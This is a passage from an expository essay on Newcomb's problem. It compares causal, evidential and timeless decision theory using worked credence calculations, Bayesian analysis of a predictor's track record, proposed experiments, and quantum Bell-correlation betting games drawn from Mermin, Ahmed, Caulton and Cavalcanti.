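At the standard payoffs, even a slight suspicion that the choice really influences the opaque box's contents can make one-boxing rational for a causal decision theorist. The philosopher Dilip Ninan builds an argument on this in *Illusions of Influence in Newcomb's Problem*, an unpublished manuscript from 2006. According to the online essay *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test*, he shows that a credence of about 0.1% in such influence is enough by CDT's own standards.

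The credence q must exceed k/M, or a slightly higher figure if the influence is imperfect. With d at 0.98 the threshold is 0.102%, so the chooser in the worked example, who gives C exactly 0.1%, falls just short. For her, the possible causal link adds $980 to the expected value of taking one box. That is $20 less than the $1,000 she gains by taking both, so under CDT she should take both.

Ninan is a two-boxer, and uses the argument to explain why one-boxing tempts people. In the problem as stated, the choice can't affect the contents, so he thinks two-boxing is right. But readers who imagine themselves in front of the boxes, knowing of a thousand correct predictions, can't quite believe that the choice has no effect. Their doubt makes one-boxing attractive, and they mistake that attraction for an answer to the problem as stated. A later version of *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach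 test* reports the stronger claim that it would not be rational for the player to be certain that she had no influence.

Ninan's claim seems right about a real player. She has never seen how the closed box works, and conjurors often deceive careful observers. Neal avoids the difficulty by stipulating that his players have evidence so strong that, while deliberating, they ignore the possibility of being wrong about the setup. Both positions are coherent, but only Ninan's applies to an unexplained predictor, since a chooser who doesn't know the method can hardly be certain what it rules out.

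A causal decision theorist has another reason to hesitate to two-box, which is that she might be a simulation. Neal recommends two-boxing against a predictor who uses statistical patterns and one-boxing against one who simulates the player's thoughts. Suppose she isn't sure which kind she faces. Suppose also that, if there is a simulation, she is equally likely to be it or the real player, and that both want the real player to get the money. Then she should one-box if her credence that there is a simulation is above about 0.2%.

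Ninan's argument can be tested as an explanation of why people one-box. If they do so only because they have a 0.1% credence that their choice has a causal influence, they should switch to two boxes once the open box holds a little more than $1,000. To keep one-boxing, they would need a credence of 1% at $10,000 and 10% at $100,000. Someone who would still leave $100,000 behind either gives a lot of credence to causal influence or isn't reasoning as a causal decision theorist.

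*Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test* describes an experiment of this kind, in which the open box starts with one cent and the amount rises gradually to $100 million. Almost everyone would one-box at the start and switch at some point. The essay points out that close to a person's switching point, her choice may depend on a momentary distraction or on thermal noise in her brain, which no physical predictor could foresee. If so, d shrinks there, and the exact boundaries in the worked example are really blurred regions. This doesn't affect the verdict at the standard payoffs, because $1,000 is far from $49,980.

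### Is this like Pascal's mugging?

If the open box holds one cent and a million dollars is at stake in the other, TDT recommends one-boxing to anyone whose credence in C and L together is above about one in 98 million. It may seem absurd to base the choice on such a remote possibility. This worry resembles an objection to expected utility called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay you many times over. If you doubt him, he promises more. He can raise the promised reward faster than your belief in him falls, so at some point handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

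The standard Newcomb problem is far less extreme. A probability of 0.1% is small, but people sensibly buy insurance against less likely events. The prize is also fixed in advance, so the predictor can't overcome a player's doubts by raising it.

The evidence also differs. If the mugger might have magic powers, he might equally be testing people and planning to reward those who refuse him. Nothing favours either story, so there is a case for letting them cancel out. In the player's case, the thousand games count against the opposite story, a device that fills the box only for two-boxers (the fourth dependency hypothesis), because such a device would have produced the opposite results. She might still imagine that the rule is about to reverse, but she has no reason to give this as much credence as a rule that stays the same.

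Some philosophers would treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. In the worked example, this would remove C and lower the TDT agent's switching point only slightly, from $49,980 to $49,000. But the result depends on how finely she divides the explanations. Her 5% for L might consist of a hundred methods of modelling her reasoning, each with a probability of 0.05%. If she ignored every possibility of 0.1% or less, she would ignore all of these methods as well as C, and would take both boxes even to gain one cent.

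She could instead apply the cut-off to the total probability that the contents depend on her. But if a causal decision theorist ignored a total probability of 0.1% and the open box held a cent, she would give up an expected $980 to keep the cent. This looks like a worse mistake than taking an unlikely explanation seriously.

The worry becomes more serious when the stakes are high on both sides. Suppose k is still $1,000 but M is $100 billion. The required credence is again about one in 98 million, and acting on it now costs $1,000. Nobody can tell whether their credence in a hidden trapdoor is above or below that figure, so the inequality can't be used to decide. The assumption that utility is proportional to money also fails here for an ordinary person, because $100 billion isn't worth a hundred thousand times as much to her as $1 million. If the prize were something whose value does keep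 adding up, such as lives saved, the difficulty would remain, but it would be a difficulty for expected utility in general and would affect CDT and EDT as much as TDT.

### When the choice is evidence about the mechanism

All of these calculations held the credences fixed while comparing the two acts. *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom 2001) describes a case where this is impossible. The predictor may have already made its forecast and filled the box accordingly, as in the standard problem, or it may be waiting to see what the player does and will put in the million only if she takes one box. It moves first about half the time.

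There is also a metapredictor with an excellent record of predicting what both the predictor and the player will do. It tells the player that either she will take both boxes and the predictor will move after her, or she will take one box and the predictor has already moved.

Her choice is now evidence about whether she has any causal influence. An EDT agent can easily handle this by using different credences for each act. Suppose the metapredictor's statement is 99% likely to be true whichever act she chooses, and an early forecast is 99% accurate. If she one-boxes, the box is full unless the predictor made an early, incorrect forecast, so one-boxing has an expected value of $990,100. If she two-boxes, the predictor will almost certainly see her do it, so the expected value is only $1,100.

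A causal decision theorist has more trouble because, as Bostrom puts it, "a preliminary decision about what to choose seems to undermine itself." Let p be her credence that the predictor hasn't moved yet. One-boxing is better for her if pM > k. If she expects to two-box, she should believe the metapredictor and conclude that the predictor hasn't moved yet, in which case her choice would determine the contents and she ought to take one box. But if she expects to one-box, she should conclude that the contents are already settled and take both.

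How reliable the metapredictor must be for this to happen depends on the payoffs. With a 99% reliable metapredictor, a causal decision theorist who expects to one-box still has a 1% credence that the predictor is waiting. That chance is worth $10,000 to her, more than the $1,000 in the open box, so she sticks to one box. At the standard payoffs, she keeps reversing her decision only if the metapredictor is more than 99.9% reliable, so that expecting to one-box leaves her with less than Ninan's 0.1% credence that the predictor is waiting.

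The TDT agent's position depends on how the predictor makes its early forecasts. If they follow her reasoning, she one-boxes without any circling, because the contents depend on her decision, whether the predictor moves early or late. Suppose she gives this only 5% credence, and d is 0.98 for an early forecast. If she is sure that the predictor has already moved, one-boxing is still worth an extra $49,000 to her before she subtracts k, so she still one-boxes at the standard payoffs.

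With $100,000 in the open box and an almost perfect metapredictor, she has the same problem as the causal decision theorist. If she expects to one-box, the contents probably don't depend on her, and two-boxing is better because the $100,000 is worth more than the small chance that they do. If she expects to two-box, the predictor is probably waiting, and one-boxing is better. This assumes that her reasoning doesn't affect when the predictor moves. Under TDT, she should then keep her credence about the timing fixed when she compares the two acts, but that credence changes whenever she changes her mind about what she will do.

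## How likely is each explanation, given only a track record?

The worked example used assumed credences, but a real chooser has little to go on except a thousand correct predictions. This record almost rules out luck, but it may give her no evidence about which of the other explanations is right.

### What a thousand correct predictions establish

Bayes' rule gives the odds between two explanations after she has seen the record. She multiplies the odds she gave them beforehand by the ratio of how probable each makes the record:

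P(H₁ | record) / P(H₂ | record) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(record | H₁) / P(record | H₂)].

A method that is right with probability r in each game, independently of the other games, gets a thousand in a row right with probability r¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Accuracy of the method | Chance of 1,000 correct predictions in a row |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing by coin toss) | About 1 in 10³⁰¹ |
| 77% | About 1 in 3 × 10¹¹³ |
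| 99% | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 100% | 100% |

Suppose that before seeing any games, she gives luck a probability of 999,990 in a million. She divides the remaining 10 in a million among the other explanations, giving 1 to C, 2 to L and 7 to G. If each of these three would make the predictor nearly perfect, then after a thousand games luck has a negligible probability, and C, L and G have risen to 10%, 20% and 70%. Their ratio is still 1 : 2 : 7, and further successes wouldn't change it.

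One of the earlier choosers gave N a credence of 98.4% because she thought the record was luck. Nobody could reasonably think that after watching a thousand games, but she could still give N a high credence for other reasons. The record might be fake, the link might have stopped working, or the link might not extend to people like her.

The record can also favour one explanation over another if they allow different degrees of accuracy. A thousand successes in a row are about 8,500 times more likely with a method that is 99.9% accurate than with one that is 99% accurate. Neal describes how a predictor could use ordinary statistics, sorting people by facts such as where they were born and whether they have taken a philosophy course. In one example, 80% of people are in a category where 5% one-box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. A predictor who goes by the majority in each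 category correctly predicts about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If the predictor must be equally accurate about both, it can reach at most 77%, which makes a thousand successes in a row extremely unlikely. Finer categories would help, but Neal thinks that only simulating the player's thoughts could make the predictions almost perfect.

If Neal is right, a flawless record is evidence against the cruder versions of G and for L. But it is also evidence for trickery, because a trickster can make the record as accurate as they like.

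### What sets the starting odds

Physics gives little support to backward causation, since nobody has found a way to send a signal into the past. Most of her credence in C should therefore come from the possibility of devices such as the trapdoor. Neal mentions that McKay (2004) wondered whether a player might reasonably conclude that her choice affects the earlier prediction. McKay decided that backward causation brought too many problems, and considered cheating instead.

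Some kinds of trickery belong in N. If the earlier players were accomplices who chose as the predictor told them to, their games are no guide to what will happen to a stranger. A predictor could also guess 2,000 games by tossing a coin, get about 1,000 right, and publish only those. This would explain a published record as well as real skill does, but it couldn't explain a thousand consecutive games that she had watched herself.

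Picking the best of many predictors is a problem only for short records. If a thousand people each guess the winners of ten games by flipping a coin, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. No realistic number of guessers would produce a run of a thousand correct guesses.

Even a skilled predictor might begin with a fake record. To use Neal's method, it has to find out how people choose when they believe it is accurate, so it must convince some of them before it is. Neal suggests that it could bribe people to say they had played before. Once its statistics are good enough, it can start making real predictions that are as accurate as it had claimed. A player who only hears about the record can't easily tell whether the predictor has reached that point.

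Neal also discusses an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992), who told 40 people that a program from MIT had analysed their earlier answers. They also said that 92% of people who took one box had found the prize in it, compared with 17% of people who took both. The program did not exist, but 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule using the earlier answers would have predicted the participants' choices correctly about 70% of the time. Neal points out that this figure is probably too high, because they picked the rule using the same 40 people.

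L and G include some familiar methods. People often predict a friend's decision by imagining how she will think about it, and from her habits and background. None of these methods is nearly perfect, and neither a complete simulation of a person nor a gene that settles her choice is available today. A perfect simulator is therefore unlikely, but so are a perfect gene test, a trapdoor and a team of accomplices. Since one of them apparently explains the track record, the chooser has to judge how likely each is compared with the others.

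Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely. With $1,000 in the open box, the imprecision hardly matters, because TDT recommends one-boxing if her combined credence in C and L is just over 0.1%. Trapdoors and simulations are among the few things that could produce a flawless record, so a lower credence would be hard to justify. With $100,000 in the open box, she would need a credence of a little over 10%, and reasonable people could disagree about whether hers should be that high.

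### Are the earlier players like her?

A record of other people's games is evidence about hers only if she resembles them in the right ways. Statisticians call the group they compare a case to its reference class, and choosing the wrong one leads to bad decisions. For example, people who throw away expensive things tend to be rich, but someone who throws away her watch because she read this is no more likely to be rich, since the statistic describes people who had other reasons. A naive EDT agent makes this mistake if she treats herself as a random member of the group that performed an act, when she would be performing it because of a calculation that few of them made.

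She can't easily assume that she is an exception to a perfect record, though. Suppose that 1% of players are of some unusual type, and the predictor can only guess what they will do. It then has only a 0.7% chance of getting through a thousand games without a mistake. If 0.1% of players are of that type, the chance is 61%. The record is strong evidence that the predictor can handle any fairly common type of person, but weak evidence about rare types. Neal makes a similar point informally, saying that it is easy to believe you are one of the 10% a predictor gets wrong, but hard to believe you are one of the 0.01%.

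People who choose by calculating conditional expected utilities may well be as rare as one in a thousand, so it would help to know whether any had played before. Suppose ten had, and the predictor was right about all of them. A chooser who initially thought every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely for such people should now assign a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, to the predictor being right about her. Sjölander's causal models can represent this, because they include each agent's decision theory as a variable. An EDT agent should use the rate at which one-boxers who follow EDT find the box full, which may differ from the rate for one-boxers in general.

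She may also already know enough that her choice gives her no further evidence. Neal discusses a game-show story by Viger, Hoefer and Viger in which an oracle asks one contestant a single question, whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty. But she knew that nearly all such students take both, so she could have worked out before choosing that the box was empty. EDT would then have recommended taking both boxes.

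Neal also calculates intermediate cases. Suppose the predictor is 70% accurate overall and uses two categories, which contain 80% and 20% of the population. A player knows which category she is in but has no idea how people in either tend to choose. She should think the predictor is about 72% likely to be right about her if she is in the larger category, and about 63% likely if she is in the smaller one.

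The figures can change much more if she has opinions about how others choose. In Neal's most extreme example, a player in the smaller category should think the predictor 77% likely to be right if she one-boxes and 29% likely if she two-boxes. For her, d is about 0.06 instead of 0.4. An EDT agent in her position would give up $1,000 to one-box, but not $100,000.

A TDT agent has a different reason to ask about the earlier players, because how they decided is evidence about the predictor's method. If nearly all of them acted on impulse, the predictor may only be able to read impulses, which fits G at least as well as L. If many of them wavered for an hour and it still predicted their final choices, G becomes less likely. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) distinguishes what a player believes about herself from the system that makes her decisions, which she may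 know only imperfectly. On that analysis, the best choice depends heavily on how strongly she believes the predictor knows more about this system than she does.

### May an EDT agent use causal knowledge?

An EDT agent who corrects for differences between herself and earlier players seems to rely on knowledge of causes. Some critics say she is then no longer following EDT. They give the example of an HIV treatment that doctors mostly reserve for patients who are already very ill. Treated patients die more often than untreated ones, even though the treatment helps. An agent who only compares the two death rates will withhold the treatment, and her patients will die. To avoid this, she has to know that severe illness leads both to treatment and to death.

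If the records showed how ill each patient was, she could compare patients who were equally ill. The critics therefore consider a harder case with two rounds of treatment. A coin toss decides who gets the first treatment. Doctors decide on the second after checking the patient's vital signs, which depend on the first treatment and on a hidden state of health that also affects survival. The overall death rates for each combination of treatments are misleading, because hidden health influences who gets the second treatment. Comparing only patients with the same vital signs is also misleading, because the first treatment works partly by changing those signs. Statisticians have a formula that gives the right answer, but they derive it from the causal diagram.

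EDT's defenders reply that the death rates in the records are not the agent's own conditional probabilities. A doctor who follows EDT asks how likely this patient is to die if she herself gives the treatment, given everything she knows. Her decision depends on the patient's hidden health only through the vital signs she has already seen. Once she has taken those into account, her decision is no further evidence about his health, and her conditional probability equals the causal one, so she gives the treatment. She uses causal knowledge only as part of the evidence for her probabilities, as she might use her knowledge of chemistry.

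The critics answer that she couldn't have got this knowledge from the frequencies. The frequencies can be the same whether A causes B and B causes C, or C causes B and B causes A, but changing A can affect C only in the first case. They think a decision theory that needs this information should include it explicitly, as CDT does.

The defenders seem right that EDT allows this, since an agent's credences can depend on any evidence she has. But the reply reduces EDT's apparent advantage when the predictor is unexplained. In the simple calculation, an EDT agent took her probabilities straight from the track record and needed no opinion about the predictor's method. Now she needs some opinion about the method, such as whether the predictor goes only by first impressions, to judge whether the record applies to someone who deliberates as she does. She still needs less of an opinion than a TDT agent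 does, because once she is satisfied that her choice is evidence about the box, she doesn't have to decide between L and G.

### Vassend's argument about doing nothing

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that some causal reasoning can't be put in terms of conditional probabilities at all. Suppose your computer usually works but sometimes freezes, and you know nothing about repairing computers. You should leave it alone, because doing so won't change how likely it is to work, whereas tinkering will make it less likely. If W means that the computer gets through the week without freezing, the natural translation for EDT is

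P(W | leave it alone) = P(W)

P(W | tinker) < P(W).

But P(W) is an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely you are to do each thing. If one is below the average, the other must be above it. Say the computer has a ⅔ chance of getting through the week if you leave it alone and a ⅓ chance if you tinker, and there is a 10% chance you will tinker. Then P(W) is 0.9 × ⅔ + 0.1 × ⅓, or about 0.633, which is less than ⅔.

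The two claims are compatible if you are certain to leave the computer alone, a case that Vassend overlooks in the proof, but people who are still deciding are rarely that certain. CDT avoids this difficulty because it starts with probabilities for the undisturbed computer, which stay the same if you leave it alone, and works out how each intervention would change them.

EDT still recommends leaving the computer alone, since ⅔ is more than ⅓. Vassend accepts that an EDT agent could say that leaving it alone raises the probability of W, but thinks that saying so creates a problem. The agent's overall estimate of the computer's reliability then depends on how likely she is to interfere, so she can't set it equal to the frequency she has observed. This problem seems small, because she observed that frequency while leaving the computer alone and can use it for P(W | leave it alone).

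Vassend has a stronger point against anyone who says that an EDT agent may choose her conditional probabilities however she likes. She could then set P(cancer | smoking) equal to the causal probability, and EDT would always agree with CDT. But her conditional probabilities have to match what she would believe if she learned that she had performed the act. Under G, if she can't detect how the common cause influences her, learning that she had taken both boxes would still make her expect the closed one to be empty. EDT and CDT therefore still disagree about G, however much causal knowledge she has.

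### What data each theory needs

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares what agents would have to find out to apply each theory. To apply EDT, an agent only needs to watch similar agents face the same decision and record what they observed, did and got.

For CDT, someone has to run an experiment that randomly assigns acts to similar agents. The assignment must come from outside, so that the predictor can't foresee it and fill the boxes accordingly.

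MacDermott and colleagues find, as Yudkowsky and Soares admit, that nobody can yet say, even in principle, what data would be enough for FDT or TDT.

A thousand past games are the kind of data EDT needs, so this comparison favours EDT when nobody knows why the predictor is right. But the agent still has to decide which earlier players count as "similar", and that can be difficult.

MacDermott and colleagues also suggest a substitute for FDT that needs only observational data. The agent treats her whole decision rule as evidence, without first updating on what she has observed. They think this differs from FDT only in problems that philosophers consider questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion. But G has the same structure as the smoking lesion, so the substitute is least reliable for someone who takes G seriously.

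### Tests that would separate the explanations

Experiments can show which explanation of the predictor is more likely, even though no experiment can change the output of a computation everywhere at once. Suppose the chooser could watch some further games in which the players did unusual things. The table shows what she should expect if G involves something like a gene.

| Test | C | L | G |
|---|---|---|---|
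| Players toss a coin after the forecast and obey it | Contents still match choices | Right about half the time, unless the predictor can foresee the coin | Right about half the time |
| Players follow an arbitrary mental rule that they think of after the forecast | Contents still match | Still right, if the predictor models their thoughts in enough detail | Right about half the time |
| Players change their minds late | Contents still match | Still right, if the predictor follows their reasoning to the end | Often wrong about those who change |
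| The sum in the open box rises before the forecast | Contents still match | Forecasts change along with choices | Forecasts stay the same, and many are wrong |
| Identical twins make different choices | Contents match each twin's choice | Right about both | Same forecast for both, so wrong about one |

The coin toss mainly distinguishes C from the other explanations. If the box's contents still matched a choice made by coin toss, either the choice would be affecting the contents or the predictor could foresee how the coin would land, as Schmidt's tiny observers could. Nozick's version excludes this test because his predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the player to randomise. Neal finds this rule as odd as one that penalises players for using logarithms.

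Neal's example of a mental rule is to take one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. Few people know the answer before they do the sum. A detailed simulation of the player would do the same sum, but her genes carry no information about the result, so the rule is a good way to separate L from G.

Late changes of mind are useful evidence only if they come from the player's own thinking. If an experimenter interrupts her with a randomly chosen argument, even a good model of her might fail to predict her choice. A sign of hypnosis might be that the player plans to change her mind, or to base her choice on her phone number, and then finds that she can't.

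One test is to raise the amount in the open box from $1,000 to $900,000, which would change many people's reasoning but not their genes. The test has to happen before a predictor who relies on statistics can collect data on the new amount. Among relatives, identical twins who choose differently are the most informative. Twins who make the same choice show little, because genes also influence how people reason.

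The chooser should watch some ordinary games at the same time. If the predictor starts to get those wrong too, whatever link there was has probably ended.

### What learning the mechanism is worth

Take the chooser from the worked example, who gives C a credence of 0.1% and L 5%, and put $100,000 in the open box. If she follows TDT she takes both boxes. Someone now offers to tell her how the predictor works. The answer changes her choice only if it is C or L. She then takes one box, which is better by dM − k, or $980,000 − $100,000 = $880,000. The information is therefore worth

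0.051 × $880,000 = $44,880.

With only $1,000 in the open box, she would take one box even without the information. The information would help her only under G or N, where she could collect the extra $1,000, so it would be worth 0.949 × $1,000 = $949. It is worth the most, about $47,400, when the open box holds $49,980 and she is indifferent between the two choices.

With $100,000 in the open box, a perfect test for C alone would be worth 0.001 × $880,000 = $880 to her, and a perfect test for L $44,000. So she should pay far more to see players follow their phone numbers than to see them toss coins.

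An EDT agent with the same credences, whose self-knowledge removes none of the correlation, takes one box when the other holds $100,000. She would pay up to 0.349 × $100,000 = $34,900 to find out whether the explanation is N, because if it is, she can take both boxes.

The TDT agent's figures depend on the predictor having foreseen, under L, that she would learn the mechanism and what she would do next. If it didn't foresee this, it probably expected her to take both boxes and left the closed one empty, so she would learn the mechanism too late to benefit.

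Learning what is in the box is different from learning how the predictor works. Neal discusses a story by the philosopher John Pollock in which the predictor relies on a gene, and the player can take a test that shows which variant she has. Pollock thinks she should take both boxes whatever the result, and concludes that she should also take both without the test and shouldn't pay $500 for it. A TDT agent who knows that the explanation is G would agree.

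An EDT agent who can't detect the gene's influence would refuse the test even if it were free. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, half the population has each variant, and agreeing to the test is no evidence about which one she has. If she takes the test and then takes both boxes, she can expect $501,000. If she skips the test and takes one box, she can expect $990,000. Neal quotes a reply from Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, that she faces different problems before and after the test, because her choice is evidence of what is in the box only while she doesn't know the result. This shows that she is consistent, but she is still turning down free information to preserve a correlation between her choice and the contents of the box, which her choice can't affect.

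## What if the correlation has no ordinary causal explanation?

Every explanation of the predictor's record considered so far involves a cause, a common cause or no lasting link at all. Physicists have found one kind of correlation that doesn't clearly fit any of these. The measured properties of "entangled" particles remain related however far apart the particles travel. Physicists have tested the frequencies many times and agree on them, but they still disagree about what causes what. We can therefore use entangled particles to compare the decision theories when the statistics are excellent but the causal diagram is in dispute.

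### Mermin's device

The physicist David Mermin (1981), in *Quantum Mysteries for Anyone*, describes a device that shows the puzzle without any physics. A box sends two particles in opposite directions, one to each of two detectors. Each detector has a switch with settings 1, 2 and 3, and flashes red or green when its particle arrives. Nothing connects the detectors, and the experimenters can choose the settings at random after the particles have left the box. Over many runs they find that

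- when the two settings are the same, the lights always match;
- when the two settings are different, the lights match a quarter of the time.

The perfect matching suggests an obvious explanation. Perhaps both particles carry the same plan, which fixes the colour for each setting. The plan RRG, for example, gives red at settings 1 and 2 and green at setting 3. The particles leave before anyone has chosen the settings, so they must carry identical plans in every run, including those where the settings turn out to be different. There are only eight possible plans:

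| Plan | Settings 1 and 2 | Settings 1 and 3 | Settings 2 and 3 | Share that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR or GGG | Match | Match | Match | 3 in 3 |
| RRG or GGR | Match | Differ | Differ | 1 in 3 |
| RGR or GRG | Differ | Match | Differ | 1 in 3 |
| RGG or GRR | Differ | Differ | Match | 1 in 3 |

With three settings and only two colours, at least two settings must share a colour. So whatever mixture of plans the box sends out, the lights should match at least a third of the time when the settings are different. They match only a quarter of the time, and Mermin says a million runs are more than enough to rule out chance. The argument is a simple form of a theorem the physicist John Bell published in 1964.

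In a real version, each switch turns a magnet to one of three directions, 120° apart, and the detector measures the particle's spin along that direction. If the angle between the two magnets is θ, quantum mechanics gives the probability of a match as cos²(θ/2). This is 1 when the magnets are aligned and ¼ when they are 120° apart.

Each detector's light is red half the time, however the other detector's switch is set. Changing one switch affects only the probability that the two lights match, and nobody can detect that effect without comparing the two records. The device therefore can't send messages. It also can't explain how Newcomb's predictor succeeds. Suppose a player chose her boxes by turning one switch, and the light at the other detector determined whether the closed box was full. The box would be full half the time for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, so d would be zero.

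### Betting on a match

Ahmed and Caulton argue in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* (2014) that CDT can advise people to bet against the observed frequencies. Schwarz describes a game from a book by Ahmed in *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*. The player chooses a different setting for each of two detectors. She can then bet that the lights will match, which pays $2 if she is right, or that they will differ, which pays $1. By the observed frequencies, the first bet is worth ¼ × $2 = $0.50 and the second ¾ × $1 = $0.75, so an EDT agent bets that the lights will differ.

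Now suppose the player thinks that the particles do carry plans, and that the lights match less than a third of the time because the plans are correlated with the settings people will choose. Bell called this hypothesis superdeterminism. If she follows CDT and believes that her choice of settings doesn't affect the plan, she treats the plan like the contents of Newcomb's closed box. She gives each plan the same probability whichever settings she considers. Let m₁₂, m₁₃ and m₂₃ be her resulting probabilities of a match for the three pairs of settings. Every plan produces a match for at least one pair, so

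m₁₂ + m₁₃ + m₂₃ ≥ 1.

Her best bet on a match is worth, in dollars, twice the largest of these probabilities. Her best bet on a difference is worth 1 minus the smallest. That is at most the sum of the other two, and so at most twice the largest, which makes betting on a match at least as good for her. If a match pays $2.50 instead of $2, betting on a match is strictly better. For example, if all three probabilities are ⅓, she values a $2.50 bet on a match at about 83 cents and a bet on a difference at about 67 cents. By the observed frequencies, however, the bet on a match is worth only 62.5 cents, and the bet on a difference is worth 75 cents.

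Watching other people lose this bet wouldn't change her mind, because her hypothesis predicts that they will lose. Similarly, watching one-boxers get rich wouldn't change two-boxers' minds, because they already expect it.

Ahmed and Caulton think CDT also has trouble if there are no plans and the results are correlated without any causal connection. Suppose both switches are at 3, and let x and y be the causal chances that the two detectors flash red. If neither light influences the other, they argue, the causal chance of a match is

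xy + (1 − x)(1 − y),

which equals 1 only if x and y are both 0 or both 1. A causal decision theorist who accepts that a match is certain at every setting must therefore think that all the colours are settled in advance. That amounts to a plan, so she will bet on a match in the first game.

If she thinks a match is less than certain, there is another bet that she will get wrong. It pays 1 − z dollars if the lights match at equal settings and costs z dollars if they don't. When the causal chance of a match is w, the bet is worth

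w(1 − z) − (1 − w)z = w − z.

She will refuse it if z is greater than w, even though the lights have always matched. This also lets Ahmed and Caulton extend their argument to people who give such hypotheses only a little credence. Suppose she is 99% sure that a match is certain, but gives 1% credence to a hypothesis on which the causal chance of a match is ½. Then w is 0.995. If a match wins her $1 and a mismatch costs her $999, her expected loss is $4, so she refuses. An EDT agent who trusts the record accepts and wins $1.

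### Cavalcanti's quantum analogue

Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, compares CDT with the "local hidden variable" theories that Bell's theorem rules out. These theories average over possible hidden states of the particles, using weights that don't depend on the measurement settings. CDT averages over dependency hypotheses in the same way, and Cavalcanti shows that the two formulas are identical if the agent believes her choices have only local effects.

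In Cavalcanti's game, Alice is in Amsterdam and Charlie is in Brisbane, each with a row of sealed boxes. They press a red or green button on each box, and out comes a marble of that colour marked +1 or −1. The host multiplies the numbers from each pair of corresponding boxes, then averages the products for each combination of colours. The score is

F = ⟨red, red⟩ + ⟨red, green⟩ + ⟨green, red⟩ − ⟨green, green⟩.

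Suppose each box already holds a red and a green marble with fixed numbers, a for Alice's and b for Charlie's. For any one pair of boxes,

F = a_red(b_red + b_green) + a_green(b_red − b_green).

Charlie's two numbers are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2, which makes F either 2 or −2 for each pair. The average of F can't be above 2 if the numbers are independent of the buttons. With entangled particles, it can reach 2√2, or about 2.83. Alice can take $1,000 and leave, or play for a million dollars, which she wins if the average is above 2.8. Almost everyone who plays wins. But if she follows CDT and holds the numbers on the marbles fixed, she expects the average to be at most 2 and takes the $1,000.

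Alice can't use the tickle defence here. Cavalcanti points out that if hidden states exist, nobody can know them even in principle, since anyone who knew them could send signals faster than light. So Alice's choices are still evidence about the marbles, however well she knows her own mind.

In a note to *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, Ahmed and Caulton object that Cavalcanti treats Charlie's choices as if they were Alice's own. Alice doesn't control which buttons Charlie presses, so his choices are part of the state of the world and may be evidence about the marbles. Ahmed's game avoids this problem because one player chooses both settings.

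Cavalcanti also claims that the argument works for any credence ε, however small, in the hypotheses that limit F to 2. Alice's expected value of F is then at most 2ε + 2√2(1 − ε), so the host can set the winning score between that value and 2√2. This step doesn't work with the payoffs given. If ε is 1%, Alice is 99% confident that F will be about 2.83 for the whole set of boxes. The game is worth about $990,000 to her, so she plays. To make a slight doubt matter, the host would have to offer a small gain against a large loss, like the $1 and $999 in the earlier bet.

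Cavalcanti allows that a causal decision theorist could accept her losses and say, as Lewis said of Newcomb's problem, that the game rewards irrational people. Causal decision theorists would then accept different bets depending on their views about the causes behind quantum mechanics, even if no experiment could show which view was right.

### Causalist replies

A causal decision theorist can avoid the conflict by accepting influence at a distance. In Bohmian mechanics, for example, one detector's setting can affect the result at the other, so CDT uses the same probabilities as EDT. This conflicts with the usual reading of relativity, on which no influence travels faster than light. Backward causation also gives the right probabilities, because the choice of settings then affects the particles' earlier state. *Colloquium* (2019) surveys models of this kind, which avoid the conflict with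 relativity, but notes that physicists had begun to explore them in detail only in the previous decade. Neither reply is enough for someone unsure which account is true, because even a little credence in the wrong hypothesis leaves her open to the $999 bet.

Another reply is to change what counts as dependence. In *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper argue that CDT is about what would happen if an agent acted, and was never about causation in a deep metaphysical sense. On their view, she should work this out from the best available chances, including lawlike correlations that have no cause. In this case quantum mechanics supplies the chances, so CDT and EDT recommend the same bets.

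They also object that Ahmed and Caulton multiply the chances of the two results as if they were independent. Someone who believes in a lawlike correlation between the results denies that they are. If she did assume independence, she would bet against the evidence under EDT too.

Ahmed and Caulton anticipated part of this. They say that causal chances apply to single occasions and can vary between them, so they needn't equal long-run frequencies. But as Koberinski and colleagues point out, if the chances on every occasion obey Bell's limit, their average must obey it too. The observed frequencies break that limit. The chances and frequencies can be reconciled only if the settings select an unrepresentative sample of the occasions, which brings back superdeterminism.

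Schwarz doubts that any coherent kind of chance measures causal influence in the way the argument needs. Suppose both switches were at 3 and the run is over, but the player hasn't seen the lights. Buying a bet on a match has no influence on the result. If the lack of influence made the chance of a match ½, the chance would be ½ even though the lights had already matched.

These replies seem to succeed against the version without plans, but they are weaker against superdeterminism. Against superdeterminism, Koberinski and colleagues appeal to a theorem that rules out fixed values for all possible quantum measurements, but a plan for three settings needs far fewer values. They also claim that the agent's actions are no evidence about the outcome. This is true of her choice of bet, but not of her choice of settings, which can change the probability of a match from ¼ to 1. Still, a superdeterminist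 who follows CDT loses for the same reason as a two-boxer, so the game gives a committed two-boxer little new reason to change her mind.

Counting lawlike correlations could also change what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. Koberinski and colleagues still two-box when the open box holds $50 and a personality test that is right 60% of the time determines whether the closed box holds $1,000, a case where a common cause explains the correlation. If a predictor's success reflected a basic law with no common cause, their version of CDT would seem to recommend one-boxing. A commenter on *Another problem with CDT, involving Bell’s Theorem* points out that physics describes the two particles with a single shared wavefunction, while nothing comparable links a player to the predictor.

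### What can timeless decision theory say?

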